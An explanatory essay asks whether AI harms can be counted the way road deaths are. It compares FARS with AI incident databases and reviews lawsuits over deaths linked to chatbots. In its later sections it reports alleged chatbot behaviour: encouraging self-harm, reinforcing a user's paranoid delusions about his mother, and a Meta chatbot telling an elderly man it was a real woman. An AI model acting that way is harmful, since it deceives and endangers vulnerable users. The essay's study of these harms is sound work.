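# What counts as a casualty statistic for AI systems?

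## What did counting road deaths do for vehicle safety?

A casualty statistic is a regularly published count or rate of serious harm, defined the same way each time, that a regulator can use to compare products and judge rules. Road deaths are the familiar example. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety in the United States, publishes the number of road deaths every year, along with the rate per mile driven. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no obvious equivalent, and the road figures are a natural starting point for asking whether it could have one.

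The AI products at issue are mostly chatbots, which answer messages in ordinary language, and agents, which take a series of actions with software tools to complete a task, such as fixing a program. Either can cause harm by making a mistake or because someone deliberately misuses it. Misalignment is a separate problem, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users don't intend.

Some terms used in car safety also apply to AI systems. A count is the number of harms. Exposure is the amount of use during which harm could have occurred, usually measured for cars in miles driven. A rate is the count divided by the exposure. Severity is how bad each harm is, and counting only deaths avoids the need to grade it. Attribution, the weakest part of the road figures, is the judgement that a product caused or contributed to a harm.

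### How the count is made

The death counts come from the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), which NHTSA has run since 1975. FARS is a census, so it is meant to include every qualifying crash. According to NHTSA's *Fatality Analysis Reporting System*, a crash qualifies if it involves a motor vehicle travelling on a road customarily open to the public and someone inside or outside the vehicle dies as a result within 30 days.

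NHTSA compiles FARS from existing records rather than investigating fatal crashes itself. Under a five-year agreement with an agency in each state, trained state employees gather police crash reports, vehicle registrations, driver records, death certificates, toxicology results and ambulance reports, and code them into more than 170 standard data items. All of these records would be kept even if FARS did not exist.

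Collecting the data still takes a lot of work. *NHTSA's Fatal Accident Reporting System*, an early account by Sebastian and Flemons, two statisticians who helped to run the system, describes analysts walking or driving to other offices to fetch documents, and staff turnover that at times brought in more than one newcomer a month nationally. A later NHTSA brochure, *Fatality Analysis Reporting System* (2014), describes software that automatically rejects codes that do not exist and codes that contradict each other, such as a crash time of 11 a.m. with the light recorded as dusk.

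An estimated 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million vehicle miles, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). In 2024, there were 39,254 deaths, a rate of 1.19. The newest figures, for January to June 2026, are 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02, compared with 17,175 and 1.05 in the same months of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

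Recent numbers like these are projections. State records take a long time to complete, so NHTSA fits a statistical model to faster, rougher monthly reports, then replaces the projection when the full files arrive. The mileage comes from the Federal Highway Administration. FARS alone cannot yield a rate because it contains only fatal crashes.

### Whom the definition leaves out

The National Safety Council, a nonprofit that also tracks road deaths, estimates 18,846 deaths for the first half of 2025 in its *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates*. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 8,120 and 9,055 for the two quarters, or 17,175 in total. The Council's figure is higher by 1,671 deaths, nearly a tenth of the federal total.

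Two rules explain most of the difference between the National Safety Council's count of road deaths and NHTSA's. The Council works from death certificates and includes anyone who dies within a year of the crash, while NHTSA stops at 30 days. The Council also includes deaths in driveways, in parking lots and on private roads, while NHTSA counts only those on public roads. The Council's *Comparison of NSC and NHTSA Estimates* puts the number of deaths NHTSA leaves out each year at 800 to 1,000 because of the 30-day cutoff and another 900 to 1,900 because of the public-road rule.

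That comes to 2,900 a year at most, or about 1,450 for half a year, which is a little short of the gap. NHTSA tracks crashes off public roads in a separate system, and its *Non-Traffic Surveillance* (2022) gives a higher estimate, an average of 2,449 deaths a year from 2016 to 2020. With that figure, the sum roughly matches the gap, though both half-year totals are provisional and the match may be a coincidence.

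| | NHTSA | National Safety Council |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed between crash and death | 30 days | One year |
| Places | Public roads | Public roads, driveways, parking lots, private roads |
| Deaths, first half of 2025 | 17,175 | 18,846 |
| Deaths, first half of 2026 | 16,750 | 18,460 |
| Deaths per 100 million miles, first half of 2025 | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| Deaths per 100 million miles, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

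The choice of count hardly matters for tracking the overall trend, since both counts fell by 2 to 3%. It matters more for studying a particular danger, because the people missing from the traffic count differ from those in it. About a third of those who die off public roads are outside the vehicle. Streetsblog's *The Death Toll From Cars Is Even Higher Than You Thought* (2014) describes a four-year-old boy who was left out of the federal traffic total because the vehicle that killed him hit him in a driveway. A regulator who looked only at FARS would understate any hazard that arises mostly in driveways.

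### Per mile or per person

The American record depends more on the choice of denominator than on the choice of numerator. According to the International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Annual Report 2025* (2025), the United States had 11.6 road deaths per 100,000 inhabitants in 2024. Of the 35 countries with validated data, only Costa Rica and Colombia had higher rates, and Norway had the lowest, at 1.6. Per billion vehicle-kilometres, the United States had 7.8 deaths (in 2023), the same as Czechia and slightly more than South Korea and Poland, at 7.3, while Norway had 1.9. The American death rate is therefore about seven times Norway's per inhabitant, but only about four times Norway's per kilometre driven.

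Zipper (2026), in *US Roads Look a Lot Safer If You Use This Metric*, points out that the United States has more than twice as many road deaths per inhabitant as Czechia or South Korea. The per-kilometre comparison differs largely because Americans drive more.

Organizations disagree about which of these measures is right. Smart Growth America's *USDOT claims record low traffic deaths* calls the per-mile rate "ludicrous" and repeats Zipper's comparison of it to trying to cut cancer deaths per cigarette smoked. If driving itself puts people at risk, a country can improve its rate by driving more without making anyone safer. The International Transport Forum regards deaths per distance as the best indicator, at least in theory, of how safe a road network is, because it measures exposure directly. The two sides are probably answering different questions. The per-mile rate suits someone judging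 a car or a junction, who wants to know the danger in each mile of use, but someone judging a country's transport policy has reason to ask why people drive so many miles.

In 2025, mileage rose by 0.9% and deaths fell by 6.7%, so little of that year's improvement in the death rate came from extra driving. Smart Growth America had guessed, without running the numbers, that much of it did. The group's concern about extra driving is better supported over a longer period. In 2014, 32,744 people died, a rate of 1.08 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. The rate was almost the same in 2025, at 1.10, but nearly 3,900 more people died.

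A count alone can be just as misleading. In the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic kept many drivers at home, 9,164 people died on US roads, almost as many as the 9,193 who died in the same quarter of 2019. But the number of deaths per 100 million vehicle miles rose from 1.09 to 1.43.

### A known toll, and then a law

It was well known before FARS that cars killed people in great numbers. The National Safety Council has issued annual estimates since 1921, according to the planning news site Planetizen. In *The American Automobile Designed for Death?*, Nader (1958), then a young lawyer, wrote of people becoming statistics in an annual national count of some 40,000, a number that was already widely known. By 1962, about 41,000 people were dying on the roads each year, a rate of 5.3 per 100 million miles.

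People disagreed about who was responsible for these deaths. Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer* noted in 1966 that car companies had blamed the driver for years. Nader (1959), in *The Safe Car You Can’t Buy*, objected that a preoccupation with drivers had drawn attention away from what injured people in a crash, such as doors that flew open, sharp-edged mirrors and pointed knobs on the instrument panel. He thought drivers would always make mistakes, so cars should allow for them.

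Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, singled out the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors car whose rear suspension made it prone to roll over. General Motors hired private detectives to look for damaging information about him. The essay *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) recounts how this became public, how the company's president had to apologise before the Senate, and how the publicity helped sell the book. Washington Monthly credits Nader with explaining to the public an idea that safety experts had been trying to work out for twenty years, that the design of the car and the road might matter more than the driver.

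Within the year, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which provided for federal safety standards on new vehicles. President Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966. According to Sebastian and Flemons, the Highway Safety Act of the same year created what became NHTSA and made collecting accident data fundamental to its purpose, but FARS did not begin until nine years later.

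This order of events makes it hard to say that the count caused the law, because a national toll had already been public for 45 years. A student history project, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, quotes Nader's complaint that 1,125,000 more people died before a congressional committee opened hearings on the causes of "this massive casualty count". A new account of who was responsible and a scandal with a clear wrongdoer seem to have done more to bring about the law. The count made that account worth hearing, and Nader would presumably have had a harder time attracting an audience to a hearing if he had been writing about a suspension fault whose consequences were unknown.

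### The regulator turns to recalls

The history that followed suggests that good data don't necessarily lead to good rules. The fullest account is *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), by two lawyers, Mashaw and Harfst. The 1966 Safety Act gave the new agency the job of writing performance standards, including some that would push manufacturers to develop safety technology they would not otherwise have pursued. It also let the agency oversee recalls of defective vehicles, though few people expected much from that power.

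Until 1974 NHTSA mainly wrote standards. But manufacturers and their suppliers could challenge a rule in court before anyone had tried to comply with it, and the agency lost six of the ten rulemaking cases litigated between 1968 and 1978. Judges asked for real-world evidence that a technology was feasible, which is hard to supply when the rule is meant to introduce a technology that few cars yet have.

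Many cars of the 1974 model year had a device that kept them from starting until the occupants had buckled up. Motorists hated it, and Congress banned it even though safety advocates estimated that it might save ten thousand lives a year.

Recalls met much less resistance. NHTSA persuaded the courts that more than a trivial number of failures in a safety-related part amounted to a defect, even if the agency could not show that any accident or injury had resulted. Recalls grew from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80. By the mid-1980s NHTSA had mostly stopped writing standards. It resumed around the turn of the century, mainly with rules requiring equipment that manufacturers were already fitting or planning to fit.

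FARS began just as the regulatory activity it was meant to evaluate was dwindling. Recalls, the method of regulation that prospered, had the least need of a death count. They may also have been the less useful method. Mashaw and Harfst cite a federal survey of 5,471 crashes in which the condition of the vehicle accounted for only 130, or 2.4%, and some of those resulted from worn tyres and poor maintenance. They find no solid evidence that the benefits of mass recalls approach the costs, though they mention one econometric study in which recalling a model cut its accidents by about ten percent.

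### What the count is good for

Deaths per mile have fallen by roughly four-fifths since 1962, but it is uncertain how much of that decline is due to regulation. Mashaw and Harfst report that NHTSA's own research suggests much of the decline since the agency's founding would have happened anyway, for reasons other than safety technology. The effect of counting is even less certain, since the United States has an excellent database of road deaths, FARS, and a worse recent record than other rich countries. The National Academies' *Tackling the Road Safety Crisis* (2024) compares ten rich countries from 2000 to 2021. Deaths per 100,000 people stayed between 10 and 15 in the United States, which had FARS throughout, and fell to between 2 and 5 in the other nine. According to the International Transport Forum, American road deaths rose by 20% from 2014 to 2024, while the combined total for the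 other 34 countries in its figures fell by 12%.

The stronger case for the count is that it helps evaluate safety measures, which is what NHTSA designed it to do. The agency's 2014 brochure describes one of its purposes as providing an objective basis for judging whether vehicle standards and highway programmes work, and lists speed limits, motorcycle helmet laws, alcohol laws and the effectiveness of airbags among its uses. Because each record describes the vehicle, the road and the people as well as the death, a researcher can compare a state before and after a helmet law, or cars with and without a device. When NHTSA recently asked whether FARS had practical utility, the National Safety Council replied that it and its off-road companion were foundational to nearly every evidence-based decision on road safety in the country. The Council uses such data heavily and has an interest in keeping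 them, but the range of uses makes its claim believable.

A public series also lets outsiders check what officials say about it. In April 2026, NHTSA announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* that traffic deaths had fallen "to record lows". Its own table, published the same month, shows fewer deaths in 2014, 2015 and 2019 than in 2025, though the 2025 fatality rate was the second lowest on record.

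### Six tests

Counting road deaths works because roads automatically meet six conditions, which are therefore easy to overlook. Each condition is a test for any proposed casualty statistic.

1. A discrete event. A crash has a time and a place, and one crash is plainly separate from the next, so an analyst can open one file for each.

2. An undisputed outcome. People seldom argue over whether somebody has died. Injuries from the very same crashes are another matter. Sports Illustrated's *Imperiled Freedom of the Open Road* (1962) reported that there were so many that nobody even tried to count them all precisely, and the International Transport Forum still leaves serious injuries out of its comparison between countries because the national data do not match well enough.

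3. Near-complete capture. Somebody has to learn of almost every case, preferably somebody other than the manufacturer. For road deaths the police and the officials who certify deaths do this as part of their ordinary work. Driveways show how a gap in capture can fall mainly on one kind of victim.

4. A traceable cause. Road deaths pass only half of this test. The step from crash to death is short, and the 30-day limit keeps it so. The step from product to crash is the one Nader and the car companies fought over, and a crash that a driver caused may still be one that a better car would have let everybody survive. FARS gets by because an evaluator who has nearly all the deaths can compare totals before and after a rule without settling the blame for any single crash. A measure with patchier coverage has to lean much harder on attribution in each case.

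5. Known exposure. Without mileage nobody could have seen what happened in the spring of 2020. The data are scarcer than one might think even for roads: the International Transport Forum has deaths per distance for 22 countries, against 35 for deaths per inhabitant.

6. A stable definition. NHTSA adjusts the data items in FARS a little every year, but it has left the rule for inclusion alone. Sebastian and Flemons describe the same 30-day limit that applies now, which is why it makes sense to set their 51,083 deaths in 1979 beside the 36,640 of 2025.

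## What do AI incident databases count?

Several organizations keep public lists of AI incidents, events in which an AI system contributes to harm. Some lists also include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The best known is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which Sean McGregor began building in 2018 on the model of aviation accident records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls hoping that companies and governments would share their own cases, but few have. A company that documents harm its product caused may have to give the document to someone suing it, so AIID still depends on what journalists, courts and the public reveal.

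### How a court filing became Incident 1558

On 9 April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case. The motion reportedly contained legal errors that an AI system had produced, and the AI Incident Database (AIID) now lists it as Incident 1558. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses this incident to show editors how to build a record.

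A record begins when someone sends in a source, usually a news article, along with its author and publication date. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from only 123 named contributors. Most contributors apparently send in articles they happen to read, though some run searches and keyword alerts.

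An editor then decides whether the source describes a specific event, whether the event involved an AI system, whether the system helped cause the harm, whether the harm happened or nearly happened, and whether the evidence is good enough. To judge causation, Atherton and McGregor suggest asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

The bankruptcy motion qualifies because the firm filed it. If a lawyer had caught the errors in a private draft, the editors would normally have called them a product error and left them out. The same software fault can therefore count as an incident or not, depending on whether a person checked the work.

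Before creating a record, the editor searches for an existing one. All sources about the same event, such as a second newspaper's story, a later court order or an apology, go under a single incident number. The editor dates the incident by the day the harm occurred, writes a description of about 500 characters, and tags who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess the developer from a law firm's list of clients. This is sensible, but when a firm does not disclose which tool it used, nobody can attribute the incident to a product. A regulator comparing legal drafting tools would have to leave such cases out.

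### What each rule lets in

AIID covers "an alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment. Its editors record what sources claim without ruling on whether it is true, so the database can include a death alleged in a lawsuit years before any court has heard the case.

AIID counts a near miss when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not when the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. Researchers therefore can't use AIID to learn how often built-in safeguards prevent accidents.

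Requiring a specific event also excludes many submissions. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes how submissions piled up in the review queue because they showed a risk but no realised event. AIID now files these separately as "issues".

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to read news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 groups a day concern AI. One language model discards the groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then label the individual articles,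 and the group gets the most common label. Another model compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones and merges it if they match.

The OECD defines an incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm. Because the incident definition includes a "series of events", it can cover articles about a trend, which AIID's editors would usually file as issues.

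A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. It began in 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Its definition of an incident still reflects that focus. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition as a sudden event that "becomes public" and "causes or potentially causes harm". A harm that stays private therefore does not qualify, however serious it is. On its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC also invites cases in which secrecy about a system contributed to a public backlash, and these may not have injured anyone.

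### Having a language model sort the incidents

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs the AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to categorize the incidents in AIID's reports. The tracker collects no incidents of its own, so adding its total to AIID's would count the same events twice. By MIT's classification, about half of the incidents were intentional, and the largest category is malicious use, most of it fraud and manipulation. AIID's total could therefore rise because more criminals used AI, even if no product got worse.

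It is unclear how reliable these classifications are. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot check in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents and classified each incident by cause, type of risk (broadly and in detail), severity, and risk level under the European Union's AI Act. The reviewers then settled their differences, and the MIT team compared eight language models' classifications with the agreed answers.

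The two reviewers often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, they scored 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the legal risk level. Several models did at least as well as the reviewers on severity, cause and broad type of risk. But four of the eight models did worse than chance on the legal risk level. The team had one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human level of agreement on every classification.

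That result is encouraging but weak. The team improved the instructions using the same ten incidents on which it then tested them, though it plans to hold back a fresh set for testing next time. With ten incidents, changing one answer moves some scores by ten percentage points. The comparison may also make the models look better than they are. An agreed answer contains fewer stray mistakes than one reviewer's opinion, so a model can match it more often than two reviewers match each other, even if the model is no better than either reviewer. AIID's editors had already decided what counted as an incident, so the pilot could not test how well models make that decision.

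### Why the totals are not rates

Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID), and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. The OECD monitor's incident total is about six times AIID's, although the two databases probably draw on many of the same news stories.

AIID is growing quickly. It had just over 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared, and its incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. Editors added 109 numbers from February to April 2026 and 148, or 36% more, from May to July.

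The increase does not show that harm grew by a third, because most events in the later batch happened before May. Atherton (2026) lists the event dates in *AI Incident Roundup*. Of the 148 events, 56 happened between May and July, 35 happened earlier in 2026, 53 happened in previous years, and four have no date. Incident 1476, a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, entered the database about five years later. Several notable events involving agents in late July missed the cutoff and were left for the next batch.

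The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, gives yearly totals of AIID's incidents based on when the events happened. Our World in Data charts these totals in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) and warns that the figures for past years keep changing. NHTSA's revisions end in a nearly complete file, but AIID's editors may add incidents to any year indefinitely, so the latest year is always the least complete.

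The trend in the OECD's incident count depends on news coverage. OECD researchers (2026) reported in a conference presentation that the number of incidents was rising but that incidents made up a stable share of all the AI-related events in their news feed. If so, much of the increase may reflect growth in news about AI. The stable share also does not show that AI is equally safe from year to year, because the amount of news about AI is a poor measure of how much AI is used. The OECD's working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), is appropriately titled as a study of media reports, and it describes how coverage shifts among 14 themes.

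A count of reported incidents can rise because people report a larger share of them, because people use AI more, or because each use does more harm. Telling these explanations apart requires exposure data, which are scarce. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present AIID's counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible denominator.

### Which harms get noticed

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass before it appears in a database. Someone must detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The report must then reach the database and meet its rules for inclusion. If half of the cases at each stage got through, fewer than 2% would appear in the database, and even if 80% did, only about a quarter would. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

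Some harms are much more likely to be recorded than others. A chatbot that says something shocking to an English-speaking user in the United States may be in the news within hours. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a country where English is not the main language. The model penalises people in certain postcodes, no single applicant can afford to challenge it, and the lender eventually replaces it before anyone has described the pattern. Its victims may outnumber the chatbot's, but they are unlikely to appear in either database.

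AIID's editors are trying to correct the bias towards English. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April (2026) describes searches of news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans for incidents that the editors had missed. The next batch of records includes 15 from Kosovo, about a tenth of the total, because Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. These searches make the archive more complete, but they also make it harder to compare counts over time. Readers who don't know where the editors have been looking could mistake the new records for a sudden rise in AI harm in Kosovo.

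The databases also change their rules. AI Incident Database pages describe the inclusion criteria as "adaptive", with a growing set of rules, and Atherton and McGregor issued an expanded version in October 2026. The OECD replaced its older machine-learning methods with language models in November 2024 and then began relabelling earlier entries. Neither series has yet had a fixed rule like the one that lets researchers compare road deaths in 1979 and 2025.

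### One death, or thousands of users

Even if a database covered every incident, it would still have to settle what to count. These records all come from AIID's batch for May to July 2026. Each has one number, and most describe allegations.

| Incident | What reportedly happened | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1535 | A web developer in Montreal died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT | One person |
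| 1503 | A name-reading system skipped and misannounced graduates at an Arizona college | One ceremony |
| 1585 | Discord's automated moderation wrongly banned users over harmless images | More than 8,000 users |
| 1486 | A network promoted investment scams with an AI theme | 15,500 web domains |
| 1546 | Google's earthquake alerts underestimated an earthquake and failed to send urgent warnings | Millions of people |

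The OECD's monitor is even less consistent. Some of its entries cover one person's death, but OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* covers many lawsuits and reports in a single entry. Its ten attached articles include opinion pieces and a story about ChatGPT agreeing with conspiracy theories. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Suicides Among Youth* is a separate entry on much the same subject. OECD's *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths Through Harmful Reinforcement* counts a murder-suicide in Connecticut and the unrelated suicide of a teenager, three deaths in all, as one incident. OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) treats a year's growth of nearly 900% in faked images, video and audio as one item.

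Duplicate entries, however, raise the count. The monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. Coverage of a death can go on for years, through a lawsuit, a hearing and a settlement, and any of these may produce a new entry.

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, involving four people.

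AIID had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six were about individuals, three were safety tests, and three were general stories, including one based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. A language model's estimates of the number of harms in each entry added up to between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, almost entirely because of two of the general stories. The figure for 2025 could therefore be six, 12 or as high as 110,025, depending on whether it counts entries about individuals, all matching entries or estimated harms.

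### Counting repeated failures of one model

A faulty chatbot can give the same bad answer to thousands of people. Whether to count these repetitions as one incident or many is an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues. AIID's partial solution is the "variant", a separate event involving the same system, similar causes and similar harm. But it can be hard to establish that two failures involve the same system. Atherton and McGregor caution that a product from 2022 may be technically quite different from the product with the same name in 2026.

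What a database should count probably depends on who needs the count. An engineer looking for a fault to fix wants one record per fault, since repeat reports add little, while a regulator asking which product hurts more people needs to count the people. Vehicle safety regulators keep both kinds of record. FARS counts deaths, and a single recall can cover a million cars with the same defect. An AI database could give each fault one record and list the number of people harmed separately, so that a misread graduation list would at least not count as much as a failed earthquake warning.

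Mengesha and colleagues propose a framework, SORT, that requires a researcher to name the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe before counting anything. The question then takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The researcher estimates the harm and the exposure in two periods and classifies the change. A problem is "escalating" if use and harm per use are both growing, "mitigating" if use is growing but harm per use is falling, "concentrating" if use is falling but harm per use is rising, and "receding" if neither is growing. If the evidence is too poor to tell, the researcher is supposed to say so.

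For self-harm, the researchers chose to count conversations in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that there were 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the number of bad responses rose while their share fell from 60% to a third. The researchers classified the problem as "mitigating", though their model gave that label a probability of only 59%.

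These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. They are also probably too high, because OpenAI measured the share of bad responses on particularly challenging conversations, and the estimates apply that share to all conversations about self-harm. They are still useful for clarifying that the millions are conversations that went badly, not deaths. Very few of those conversations would ever appear in the news.

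### When a floor is enough

Defenders of incident databases can concede all of this and still argue that an incomplete count is a lower bound. Mengesha and colleagues argue that because so much harm goes unreported, even a database that counts some incidents twice probably understates most kinds of harm.

A database's count is plausibly a minimum for AI harm as a whole, but a usable minimum has to meet three stricter conditions. The entries must be separate events, unlike the monitor's 77 entries on self-harm, which came down to three cases. The allegations must also be true. AIID may reclassify or remove a record if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, so even a carefully edited count can fall. Finally, the entries must count the harm in question. If the accounts are accurate, six individual cases in AIID establish that at least six people came to harm or were in danger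 of it. They don't establish a minimum number of suicides, because some of the six involved self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

A minimum count that meets these conditions can refute a claim that something never happens, and it can justify an investigation. It cannot rank products. If a database holds 12 cases for one chatbot and three for another, the second may still have more cases in reality, since the first may belong to a more famous company. The count also cannot establish a trend unless the gaps in the data stay about the same from year to year. Mengesha and colleagues compare two periods on the assumption that biases are stable and cancel out, but AIID's editors keep changing where they look.

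Vehicle recalls needed only a lower bound on the number of incidents. A few well-documented incidents involving one AI product could support the same kind of action if the records name the product.

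## How many deaths have been linked to chatbots, and what do the lawsuits establish?

Published totals of deaths linked to chatbots differ by a factor of three, even though deaths should be the easiest AI harms to count. Frances, Pierre and Simpson (2026), in *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*, report that the ten or so lawsuits known at the end of 2025 involved seven suicides. Futurism's *Quadruple It* gives nine publicly reported deaths tied to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The website LLMDeathCount listed 23 deaths in early March 2026, according to MEXC's *LLM deaths reach 23 after man dies* (2026).

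The psychiatrists counted only people whose cases had reached court, and Futurism covered only one company's product. LLMDeathCount, which covers every company, attributed 16 deaths to ChatGPT, two to Character.AI (an app in which users talk to invented characters), and one each to several other chatbots.

The site's rule for including a death is unclear. The oldest person on its list was 83, the age of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son, a ChatGPT user, killed her in August 2025. The site therefore seems to count people killed by users as well as users who died. But its total of 16 deaths is probably too low to include the eight in the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, although the attacker had used ChatGPT. *LLMDeathCount.com*, the post by brianpeiris that announced the site, describes its purpose as remembering those affected and calling out the corporations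 responsible. A memorial can do that without the strict inclusion rule that a casualty statistic needs.

### Eleven deaths or 42

Press reports, police statements and court filings up to October 2026 describe at least 42 deaths in which a chatbot reportedly played some part. Each row of this table adds a group of deaths to the row above.

| Deaths included | Running total |
|---|---|
| Suicides of users that led to a lawsuit | 11 |
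| Other suicides of users | 17 |
| Deaths after advice about drugs or medicines | 19 |
| A fatal fall and a police shooting | 21 |
| People killed by users | 40 |
| Attackers who killed themselves | 42 |

The six suicides without a known lawsuit include the earliest on the list, that of a Belgian man in March 2023. It became public because his widow gave the chat logs to journalists. Two of the six people were young women in India who, according to police, had used ChatGPT to look for information about suicide. The man who died in a fall was 76 and was hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman.

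Including killings nearly doubles the total, and Tumbler Ridge alone accounts for eight deaths. The road count is a good argument for including them, since it covers pedestrians as well as people in cars. But the chatbot's part in these killings varies widely. Adams's son had discussed his delusions about her with ChatGPT for months. In a Florida double murder, prosecutors say the suspect asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body. The AI Incident Database's editors might well reject the Florida case, since the killings would probably have happened without the AI.

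Tuovinen (2026), an academic study of AI and death, includes incidents in which an AI system was "either directly or indirectly linked" with loss of life. This broad criterion could cover nearly every case in the table, including those where the suspect could have found the same answer with a search engine.

### The first suits

Most of what the public knows about these deaths comes from lawsuits. Megan Garcia filed the first American wrongful-death suit over a chatbot in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide that February. She sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, and Google in federal court in Florida. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and breaches of Florida's consumer protection law, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*.

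In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so she made no finding about why Setzer died. Garcia and the families in four related suits settled in principle in January 2026, on confidential terms and with no admission of liability, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026). Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents Garcia, still listed her suit as active on 18 February.

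The first suit over a death linked to ChatGPT was *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine filed it in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They alleged negligence, product liability and wrongful death. On 6 November, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits in California, with claims that included assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter, as Fortune (2025) reported. Four of these suits were about users who had died by suicide, the youngest of them 17. In the other three, the plaintiffs were living users who said that ChatGPT had harmed their mental health.

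In December, Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in the same San Francisco court. According to Fortune (2025), the estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified her son's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her. He killed her and then himself. A separate federal suit covers the same two deaths. OpenAI asked the federal court to defer to the state case, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

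San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued in February, brought together twelve of the California suits so that one judge could handle their shared evidence and legal questions. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits in the group, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

### Shootings, medical advice and state lawsuits

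In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Alphabet, Google's parent company, in a federal court in California over the suicide of his son Jonathan, 36. It was the first such suit over Google's chatbot, Gemini. Jonathan had come to regard Gemini as his wife. According to MEXC, the transcripts show that Gemini told him many times that it was an AI model but kept playing the part of his wife.

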